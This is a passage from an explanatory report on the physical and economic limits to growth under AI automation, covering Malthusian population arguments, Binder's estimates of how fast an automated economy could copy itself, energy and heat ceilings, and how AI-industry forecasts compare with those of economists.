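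*The Logic of the Malthusian*, a chapter on economic history, defines subsistence income as the income at which birth rates equal death rates, so people living at subsistence need not be hungry. Caplan relies on this meaning in his reply on Econlib (2009). He accepts Hanson's conclusion for flesh-and-blood people but expects children to become expensive while entertainment, art and science become relatively cheap. Anyone willing to have one child fewer could then live very well. A family could also stay small and invest in land and other assets that gain value as the population rises. Its descendants would be a shrinking share of humanity but would not die out. One of Caplan's readers doubted that a poor majority would let such families keep their wealth.

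**Fertility.** Present trends run counter to Hanson's second step. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that the world's average birth rate has fallen from about five children per woman in 1950 to a little above two. It also reports that in countries where the average number of children women have over their lifetimes has become low, it has not recovered. Geruso and Spears conclude that low fertility will probably persist.

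Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show why inherited preferences may not reverse the decline. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have F daughters each, and a share p of those daughters stay in the group. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

**p × F < 1.**

In one of their examples, the high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of those daughters keep their mothers' preference. The other women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters adopt the high-fertility preference. The population eventually shrinks by 1.3% a generation. Arenberg and colleagues add that fertility is falling even in groups where it is high. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries they examined, and in all 16 groups they divided India's women into.

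However, small changes can reverse the result. If 85% of the daughters in the example kept their mothers' preference instead of 80%, the population would grow by 3.9% a generation. Selection would favour groups that had more children and groups that kept more of them. In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) model parents who work to pass on their traditions, and find that groups with high fertility and high retention eventually make the world's population grow again. Hanson needs only one such group to persist, and he allows between a thousand and a million years, so a few decades of falling birth rates are little evidence either way.

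**Culture.** New ways of life could keep drawing people away from large families. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model in which low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing lifestyles that favour small families. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, an online reply to Hanson, imagines ideas that spread because people put time and money into promoting them instead of having children. Hanson answered that having children can be a good way to spread an idea. Ideas could spread either way, and nobody has shown which would prevail over thousands of years.

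**Coordination.** A world government could limit births everywhere. Separate countries could also limit their own populations if they kept out invaders and migrants. Hanson replied that this would protect incomes in those countries but not necessarily raise the world's median income, which his prediction is mostly about. Average income could stay high even if most people were poor. A commenter compared limits on births to the way a body stops most of its cells from dividing and uses its immune system to kill most of the cells that escape those controls. Limits on births would have to work for far longer than any body has lived.

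Machine minds could bring on the problem much sooner, because their numbers could grow as fast as people built computers to run them. Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson almost agreed about this case. They expected machine minds to vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to keep running. They also expected human wages to fall to subsistence, because machines could do nearly all the same work. Humans could still consume far more than subsistence, but they would need income other than wages.

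## Physical limits on how fast an automated economy can grow

Machine workers could multiply as fast as factories could build them. Factories need time to produce robots, computers and more factories, and that time limits how fast the economy can grow. This limit is separate from the ceilings on matter, energy and heat. Under full automation, with AI and robots doing all the work that people now do in production, known physics and existing engineering would allow growth much faster than 10% a year, a rate many economists doubt AI will achieve. The estimates below all assume full automation.

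### The fastest an economy can copy itself

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

A simple model economy has only steelworks and machine shops, which use the same kind of machine. In a steelworks, each machine makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. In a machine shop, each machine builds one new machine a year from 10 tonnes of steel. If there are 150 machines, with 50 in the steelworks and 100 in the shops, the steelworks produce 1,000 tonnes a year. That is exactly enough for 100 new machines, so the stock of machines grows by 67% to 250. No other split gives faster growth. With 40 machines in the steelworks, there is only enough steel for 80 new machines. With 60, the shops can build only 90, and 300 tonnes of steel are left over.

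Building one machine a year therefore ties up one machine in the shops and half a machine in the steelworks, so the growth rate is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67 a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the growth rate falls to 0.57.

If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, they help to build others within the same year. The rate of 0.67 is then continuous, so output grows 95% in a year and doubles every 12.5 months. The von Neumann rates below are also continuous, and growth of 10% a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.095.

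For an economy with many sectors, the calculation uses matrices:

**x = Ax + Dx + λKx.**

Here x lists the yearly output of each sector. Some of that output goes to other sectors, which use it up (Ax), some replaces worn-out equipment (Dx), and the rest becomes new equipment (λKx). The von Neumann rate is the value of λ at which every sector can grow at the same pace with nothing left over.

### US industry without workers

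Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculated this rate for real industries in a 2026 series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, and added data on each sector's equipment and buildings. In the first part, he kept today's production methods and replaced only the workers.

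To estimate the cost of replacing workers, Binder assumes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 to mass-produce and works almost around the clock. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Its computing is done in a data centre, where a server costing $425,000, including its share of the building, replaces about 130 workers. This figure is based on the assumption that 10¹⁵ operations a second can match a human brain, but plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

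The table gives the growth rates Binder published in May 2026, after revising these costs. Each row adds one obstacle to those above it.

| | Today's hours | Today's shifts at full capacity | Around the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
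| New equipment and buildings take time | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Doubling time after all of these | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Before accounting for the last three obstacles, the central estimate is a continuously compounded growth rate of 0.788 a year, which means output grows by 120% a year and doubles in less than 11 months. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the rate would be 0.46 and output would double in 18 months.

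The same factories grow far more slowly today because there aren't enough people to staff many more of them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, while robots would account for only 1.4%.

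The result isn't specific to the United States. Using coarser data for 18 rich countries, and assuming free labour and today's working hours, Binder found an average rate of 0.54. That average excludes Britain and Ireland, whose high rates seem to come from faulty data. Germany had the lowest rate, at 0.39.

### Ore and fuel

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer deposits, which need more equipment for each tonne of metal. For most metals, this would slow growth only slightly. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital, the central rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.770, because mining is a small part of the economy.

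Copper is the scarcest of the metals that industry uses in bulk. The average ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the size of today's would have to use ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could often use aluminium instead, though motors wound with it are about 30% larger.

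Oil is a bigger problem. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels. Gas would last longer, and coal much longer, but burning enough of either would severely damage the climate.

Running everything on electricity would avoid this but slow growth. At the costs forecasters expect for 2030, the central rate falls to 0.50 on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage would not power factories through the night, so the solar figure is probably too high for an economy that runs around the clock.

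In an extreme case where all mining and drilling needs twenty times as much capital, the rate is still 0.166, or growth of 18% a year if people reinvest everything.

### Building time and consumption

Factories take time to build, and the faster the economy grows, the more output is lost during construction. If the economy doubles every 11 months, materials that spend two years in an unfinished building could have helped to produce several times their own value elsewhere.

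The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows the effect in an economy with one sector. Suppose that each unit of capital produces κ units of new capital a year, which enter service after a delay of τ years. The growth rate λ then satisfies

**λ = κ × e^(−λτ).**

With κ at 0.79 and a delay of six months, the growth rate λ is 0.59. If each unit of capital became ten times as productive, λ would rise only fourfold, to 2.4. Better machines therefore can't raise growth very far unless people also shorten the delays.

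In the full model at the central rate, a six-month delay for buildings lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.68, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.49. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. The average delay is about half the building time, because workers install some of the materials near the end.

How much people would consume depends on their preferences as well as on engineering. A standard economic model gives

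**growth rate = (λ − ρ)/η,**

where ρ measures impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. With λ at 0.59 and very little impatience, the economy grows at 0.59 if η is 1 and at 0.30 if η is 2. Binder's illustration is close to the lower figure. It gives 0.32, which is growth of 38% a year and a doubling time of 2.2 years.

That illustration allows for only a twofold rise in the capital that mining and fossil fuels need. Starting from Binder's rates for nuclear or solar power and reducing them by the same proportions for delays and consumption gives a growth rate of a little over 0.2 a year, so the economy would double about every three years.

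Even this is more than twice as fast as 10% growth. An economy with a von Neumann rate of 0.59 would need to reinvest only about a sixth of its net output to grow 10% a year.

### The first doubling would be the slowest

None of these rates would apply on the day full automation arrived, because today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. The two-sector economy likewise grows slowly if most of its machines are in the wrong sector. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looked for the fastest way to reach the best mix of capital while keeping consumption at or above its present level.

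He measured progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to multiply. Without construction delays, and with factories running around the clock, this output doubles in 2.4 years, again in another 1.4, and a third time in another 1.1. If people reinvest half of GDP and new capital takes half a year to enter service, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. If they reinvest 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, which is still average growth of 10.9% a year.

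The build-out could begin with a small investment. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13% of GDP each year into an automated sector that reinvests all its own output, and the whole economy doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve.

These figures describe physical production, and Binder does not convert them into GDP. He expects machine-made goods to become extremely cheap, which would change the prices that any conversion relies on. Real GDP could therefore grow more slowly than the number of factories, as Trammell's example of the string quartets suggests.

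### Methods suited to cheap labour

Firms chose today's production methods when workers were expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that robots and computing could do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. At that cost, a steel mill with many workers and little machinery would make more sense than a modern one, because it would need less capital for each tonne of steel. US industry has instead moved toward more machinery and fewer workers, and Binder calculates that its von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947.

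Firms could also do without offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. And they would have little reason to build machines that last for 30 years instead of cheaper ones that wear out sooner, because an economy that doubles every year grows more than a billionfold in 30 years.

Binder's central estimate with these changes is a rate of 1 to 2 a year, at which output doubles every four to eight months if people reinvest everything. He is most confident about the savings on offices and other things only human workers need, which give a rate of 0.88 if construction delays are short. The gains from older methods are less certain, because an industry's products in 1947 and 2017 are often hard to compare, and he did not repeat the tests for scarce resources.

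### A power system that repays its energy in days

So far, Binder had used only methods that exist now or existed in the past. He then asked how much the speed limit could rise with better technology, starting with energy.

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it takes to produce as much energy as its construction used. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and supplies 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all its energy went into making more panels, their number could grow by at most 10% a day, even if making them required nothing else. Today's large solar installations have a payback time of about a year, partly because manufacturers design the panels to last 25 years.

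Binder designed a solar power system to last one year. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would unroll on the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Aluminium cables carry the power, and batteries store it for the night by turning iron into rust and back.

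| Design | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time, with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km of transmission, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km of transmission, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Storage shortens the payback time over long distances, because a line that carries a steady current can be much thinner than one that must carry the midday peak.

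With a payback time of 10.4 days and nothing else to slow it down, the system could double every 7 days. But the factories that make it also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy most of them are only days or weeks old, so each has had little time to repay its own cost. Binder includes them by solving

**λ × (T + Cλ) = 1,**

where T is the payback time of 10.4 days and C measures the energy tied up in factories. Each process adds to C the days it contributes to T, multiplied by the days its plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. For aluminium smelting, those figures are 3 days and 16 days, and their product is nearly a third of the total C of 154 days squared. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time that materials spend in processing and factories spend under construction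 raises this to 16 days.

Moving materials between plants would add further delays. Even with a 12-day delay on every link in the supply chain, the four designs could double in about ten days to a month.

Some elements would run short first. The table compares the amounts the design requires with reserves and with resources, which also include known or likely deposits that are not yet worth mining. The world uses about 20 TW today.

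| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Resources (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | At most 0.19 | No estimate |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | At least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | No estimate |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 | At least 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | 1,500 |

Demand for caesium and iodine would exceed reserves at 100 TW, and demand for tin and nickel would exceed reserves at 1,000 TW. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder expects that engineers could design the light-absorbing layers without caesium. Demand for copper would equal nine-tenths of reserves at 1,000 TW.

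Covering all the world's land with this film would supply about 6,000 TW, or 300 times what people use now. Reaching that from today's level would take a little over eight doublings. At 16 days per doubling, the film would cover all the land in about four and a half months.

Nobody has built the system. Perovskite panels are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, though it would have to last a year. Binder also relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to work out how light each of 36 kinds of plant could be. He considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy needed to build the system is spread over many components, so an error in one of them would have little effect on the total.

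The whole economy might not be able to double as fast as its power supply. When Binder made energy free in a model based on existing industry, the von Neumann rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel became the bottleneck. Doubling everything in weeks would require similar improvements throughout industry, and Binder concedes that vehicles, robots and chips may be harder to speed up than solar panels.

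### From AI-directed workers to self-copying robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached similar conclusions a year earlier, using much rougher methods, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect fast growth to begin before robots can do physical work. AI would first direct human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output and make firms three times as productive through better organisation. The number of manual workers could also double if office workers who lost their jobs to AI took manual jobs. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which they round to about ten.

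The estimate of threefold gains from organisation is the weakest of the three. It comes from the gap between average firms and the best ones, and some of that gap reflects location, pricing and errors in the data, which better management wouldn't change. The gain would also happen only once, and growth would then stop unless it had another source.

Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast robots that build robots would multiply. The first compares the $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturers added in 2022 with their $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note misprints both as billions). At that ratio, factories would take about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth, and better management by AI might cut that time by half or more.

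The second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, and so repays its cost in five months. Building new factories for the robots would lengthen this to between one and two years, and free AI labour for design and planning would then shorten it to about a year. Both methods therefore give a doubling time of roughly a year, although Davidson and Hadshar also describe the likely figure as "a few years".

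They expect the doublings to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In the economy as a whole, output has to double about three times before costs halve. If the doubling time for robots started at a year and halved after every three doublings, their number would become infinite after six years. The pattern therefore has to break down at some point, as Roodman's curve does. In Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive case, the number of robots would be doubling in less than a second by the time they used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

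Living things are a more sensible guide to the maximum speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that evolution can't plan ahead, whereas engineers could accept a slow start to build machines that multiply faster later. But an automated economy might grow more slowly than these animals multiply, because it must also build things like power stations. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors conceded that it had been wrong to call the biological figures an upper bound, since the true limit could be faster or slower.

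### Chips, customers and tasks that need people

Several objections accept full automation but question whether industry could expand this quickly.

A reader of Binder's series thought that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because their supply chain is extremely complex and the equipment used to make them takes a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers could expand production of less advanced chips more easily. He also admitted that his data might hide the problem inside a larger sector. His test with tenfold computing costs supports the first part of his reply, but it shows only that an automated economy could afford expensive chips. Growth would still be delayed if paying more could not get chip-making equipment built sooner. That would be most likely in the first few years, before there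 were more factories to make the equipment.

**Customers.** Another reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled every 2.2 years, it would grow tenfold in about seven years, so this answer covers only the early part of the expansion. After that, growth would depend on people wanting new kinds of goods, or on governments and companies building to keep up with their rivals. Growth driven by such an arms race would not need consumers, but few people would call it prosperity.

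**Tasks that only people can do.** Binder argues that if AI and robots could do 19 tasks out of 20, everyone could move to the twentieth, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This estimate assumes that each task needs about the same number of people and that anyone can learn the remaining one, so it fails if that task takes years of training. Automating 19 tasks out of 20 would also mean automating most physical work. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but running a mine or a steelworks without people is much harder.

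Binder also thinks regulation could delay an expansion but would be unlikely to stop it, because any country that allowed one would soon become far richer than its neighbours. That is a political forecast, and the industry tables provide no evidence for it. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly objected that Binder's work as a whole shows such an expansion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

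### How little anyone knows about future technologies

The estimates are much less certain for machines that nobody has designed. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Ho (2026) point out that forecasters have thought carefully about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how hard particular technologies would be to develop. Some people expect AI to produce swarms of solar collectors around the Sun, or machines that build things atom by atom, within a few years of automating research. Whether it could depends on how much experimenting and building such projects would take, as well as on how many brilliant AI researchers there are.

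Denain and Ho consider the fruit-fly comparison weak evidence. It shows that physical things can double in days, but not that an industrial economy can. They would rather see people choose one technology, state what the AI can do, and estimate how long development would take. The only public example they could think of was Binder's solar power system. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for reaching other galaxies comes close, but it doesn't include estimates of how the dates would change with different AI capabilities.

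This kind of engineering on paper has sometimes worked. In 1903 the Russian rocket scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached it. Denain and Ho admit that they picked the successes, and that including failed attempts might make the record look far worse. Tsiolkovsky showed only that the journey was possible, and his equation could not have predicted how long it would take to achieve.

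## How long 10% growth could last, and what forecasters expect

Binder's estimates put the maximum growth rate of a fully automated economy well above 10% a year. If world output grew by 10% a year, it would double every 7.3 years, grow tenfold in 24 years and be about 13,800 times larger after a century. How long this could continue depends mainly on how much energy the extra output needs.

### Dates at 10% growth

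The simplest assumption is that energy use grows as fast as output. At 10% a year, it would rise from today's 20 TW to 22,000 TW in about 73 years, enough to warm the Earth by 12 K. Karnofsky's 3×10⁷⁰-fold rise in output would take about 1,700 years, compared with 8,200 years at 2% growth.

Using energy more efficiently would delay these dates. The table gives the wait in years under three assumptions, all with output growing by 10% a year.

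| Limit | Energy use grows as fast as output | Energy intensity falls by 2% a year | One-time hundredfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 K of warming | 67 | 85 | 115 |
| 12 K of warming | 73 | 93 | 122 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 95 | 121 | 143 |
| The Sun's whole output | 320 | 410 | 370 |

Energy intensity has fallen by about 1.1% a year since the 1960s. At that pace, 12 K of warming would take 83 years. It would take 109 years if GDP and energy use kept to the relationship that Hein and Rudelle found in data for 1960–2015. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would add 48 years to the time before the economy reaches each limit, even if the gain were gradual, as long as it was complete by then. A steady 2% annual improvement becomes hard to believe over longer periods, because by the time energy use matched the Sun's energy output, each joule would have to support about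 3,700 times as much economic output as it does today.

Growth would also take time to reach 10%. If it rose evenly from 3% to 10% over 20 years, every date in the first column would be about seven years later. Many forecasts of rapid growth cover only the United States or other rich countries. If the countries growing 10% a year started out using a fifth of the world's energy, and energy use elsewhere stayed constant, 12 K of warming would take about 90 years instead of 73.

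A decade of 10% growth would multiply output by 2.6. Energy use would reach 52 TW if it grew as fast, but the waste heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.03 K, so ultimate physical limits do not prevent such a decade. Supplying the energy would still be a huge task, because it would mean adding more than one and a half times today's supply in ten years. The lowest of Hein and Rudelle's ceilings would rule out a decade of 10% growth, but the next lowest is 14 times the output of 2017, and a 14-fold rise takes 28 years at that rate.

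If energy use kept pace with output through a century of 10% growth, it would rise 13,800-fold to 276,000 TW, slightly more than enough to bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. To keep warming below 7 K, people would have to get about 23 times as much output from each joule, which means cutting energy intensity by 3.1% a year, nearly three times as fast as it has fallen since the 1960s. They could also move most energy-intensive industry into space. Neither would break a law of physics, so a century of 10% growth is conceivable, but not in an economy that resembles today's and stays on Earth.

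A millennium of 10% growth would multiply output by about 2.5×10⁴¹. The number of atoms alone doesn't rule this out, since the solar system would have about 4×10¹⁵ atoms for each multiple of today's world output, equal to about seven billionths of a gram of hydrogen. Energy is the tighter limit. After about 367 years, settlers would have to travel at the speed of light to keep energy use growing by 10% a year. In the remaining 633 years, output would have to grow another 10²⁶-fold while the energy within reach grew only about ten-thousandfold, so people would have to get about 10²² times as much value from each joule. Chain-linked GDP might rise that far, since it can grow without more production, but there is no good reason to expect physical production or wellbeing to do so.

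### Whether physical limits could block explosive growth this century

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu judged in 2023 that fundamental physical limits were "very unlikely" to block explosive growth this century. They estimated that physics would allow enough computing on Earth to simulate 10¹⁷ workers, more than ten million times today's population. Even if each worker used as much energy as a person does today, there would still be room for a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase.

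They treated shortages of particular resources as a separate and more serious objection. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they estimated that built-up land could expand roughly a hundredfold. Output could then grow a hundredfold even if it had to grow in proportion to built-up land. Over 20 years, that would average 26% a year, and growth in some years could exceed 30%.

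Erdil and Besiroglu also considered how often new bottlenecks have appeared. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the beginnings of agriculture, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the slow growth of population. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They thought the true chance was much lower, because land, energy and capital all seemed to have room to expand. A single past case is very weak evidence for the 40% figure, so their estimates for particular resources matter more.

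The heat limit is compatible with their conclusion only because they count a single year in which world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak as explosive growth. If 10% growth began in 2026 and energy use kept pace, the Earth would warm by 12 K around 2099. Growth of 30% would cause the same warming in 27 years. Sustained 30% growth that began in 2050 would therefore reach the heat limit before 2080, unless people greatly improved energy efficiency or moved industry into space.

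Their own figures also imply that explosive growth would end early, since at 30% growth, energy use would increase a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold in 26 to 35 years. They based this range on sunlight and did not count waste heat, which would limit energy use to 600 to 1,100 times today's level, around the bottom of the range or below it. Physical limits therefore give little reason to deny that explosive growth could begin this century, but good reason to doubt that it could last for most of the century.

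### What forecasters expect, and by when

The highest forecasts come from people in the AI industry. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. They also cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year and beyond in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100% a year, but Douglas may have meant several doublings over the decade. Three doublings in ten years would require growth of 23% a year. According to *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Elon Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months.

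In the 2025 podcast *AI in 2040*, Epoch AI researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman expect AI to be able to do all cognitive work by about 2034 or 2035. One of them gives a 90% range that starts in 2027 and ends between 2045 and 2050. They discuss growth of about 10% a year for a few years after AI reaches that point. If AI could do every job, including physical ones, they would expect growth to average at least 30% a year for at least five years. They do not try to forecast beyond 2040.

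*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute. Without AI, growth in the model is 2%. It reaches 2.4% in a "modest" scenario, 5.4% in a "substantial" one and 15.4% in an "extreme" one. These are continuous rates, so 15.4% means output rises by 16.6% in a year. In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of cognitive work by 2030, more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects, and creates no new tasks for people. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

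Most economists' estimates are much lower. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points, generally for the next five to twenty years. The other two are 18 points, from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's GATE model. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives nearly the same range, from 0.1% to 30%.

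The two high figures are hard to compare with the others because both are total growth rates, not additions to growth, and both come from particular scenarios. Korinek and Suh's 18% assumes full automation within 20 years. GATE produces world growth of 30% by 2035 at its default settings, but Ege Erdil, who led the work on it, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. The range therefore mixes forecasts with calculations of what would happen if AI could do nearly everything.

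*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with standard forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. For the survey's "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists predicted growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists explain that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build and that businesses adopt new tools slowly.

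The next table compares these growth rates with the heat limit. The last column assumes that world energy use starts at 20 TW and grows at the rate shown.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth rate | Period | Years until 12 K of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas, as Moll and Imas interpret him | 100% | 2030s | 10 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | Decade after 2024 | 27 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 16.6% | Year to January 2030 | 45 |
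| Amodei | 10–15% | Near future | 50–73 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 5.5% | Year to January 2030 | 130 |
| Moll and Imas, suggested baseline | 4–5% | Next 10–15 years | 144–179 |
| Surveyed economists, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 2050 | 204 |
| Median survey respondent | 2.5% | Around 2030 | 284 |

Annual doubling is the only forecast here that would reach the heat limit within the period it covers. Ten doublings would multiply output by 1,024, and if energy use rose as much, waste heat would warm the Earth by more than 11 K by the end of the 2030s. Anyone who forecasts this growth therefore has to explain where the heat would go or how the economy would avoid using so much energy. The other forecasts cover periods far too short for waste heat to matter.

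### Why the forecasts differ so much

Much of the disagreement is about "weak links", tasks that limit production even when everything else becomes cheap. Coey (2026) considers them the main reason that economists expect less growth than AI researchers do, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Jones and Tonetti built a model in which firms gradually automate the production of goods and ideas. In this model, faster growth raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060 because of weak links.

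Erdil and Besiroglu give a simple way to estimate how much weak links matter. Suppose that AI makes most tasks practically free, and that people and equipment move to the remaining share of tasks, f. Output then rises by a factor of

**(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)),**

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1. At σ = 0.5, automating 90% of tasks raises output a hundredfold, enough for 48 years of growth at 10%. Automating 30% of tasks only doubles it, enough for about seven years. Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case leaves a quarter of tasks to people and sets σ at a third. Output then rises eightfold, which would support 22 years of 10% growth.

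This formula helps to explain Epoch AI's forecast. Sevilla and Edelman cite an estimate that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks that a person could do remotely. If AI took over those tasks in a decade, the formula gives additional growth of about 7% a year at σ = 0.5. Adding ordinary growth of 2% brings the total to a little under 10%. Once those tasks were automated, growth would fall back unless robots or better AI took over others. This slowdown could come long before waste heat became a problem.

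Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* describes a faster path. In the GATE model, growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating 50–70%. A doubling of output would account for less than four years of 20% growth, so sustaining that rate would require further automation or very large investment. The model is also sensitive to its settings, and Cunningham quotes one result in which growth is only 12% with 40% of tasks automated.

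Chad Jones, one of the economists behind the weak-links model, expects rapid progress in AI but only a modest increase in economic growth over the medium term, according to a journal article summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). But he told Stanford GSB (2026) that if AI and robots could do every task a person can do, standard growth models would "lead growth to explode". He thought good robots might take about another decade to develop. His view depends mainly on when the last important tasks can be automated, which cannot be inferred from physical ceilings.

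### The case against 10% growth soon

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would be about twice the usual rate or more. They accept that AI is improving extremely fast and that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour, but they argue that such growth would require five things to happen together.

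1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap. Spending does not shift to goods that need human workers or scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy large amounts of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

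None of these conditions involves an ultimate physical limit. Scarce inputs come closest, but a shortage of copper mines or grid connections could slow growth in the 2030s whether or not the Earth can eventually support a much larger economy. Moll and Imas make no claim about growth in 2080 or 2100.

The third condition reflects an old worry about automation. In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, the writer Martin Ford argued that if machines replaced enough workers, people would lose the wages they need to buy what the machines make. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, income from cognitive work is 31% lower than it would be without AI, but rising wages in other work leave workers' total income about 0.5% higher. This is only limited evidence against Ford's argument, because their model assumes away the main danger, a fall in spending that causes further job losses.

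The same scenario suggests that double-digit growth may not require all five conditions. Growth reaches 15.4% even though AI's help with research adds less than 1% to the stock of ideas by 2030. In this model, growth can exceed 10% for a single year without explosive technological progress, though keeping it above 10% for decades may require such progress.

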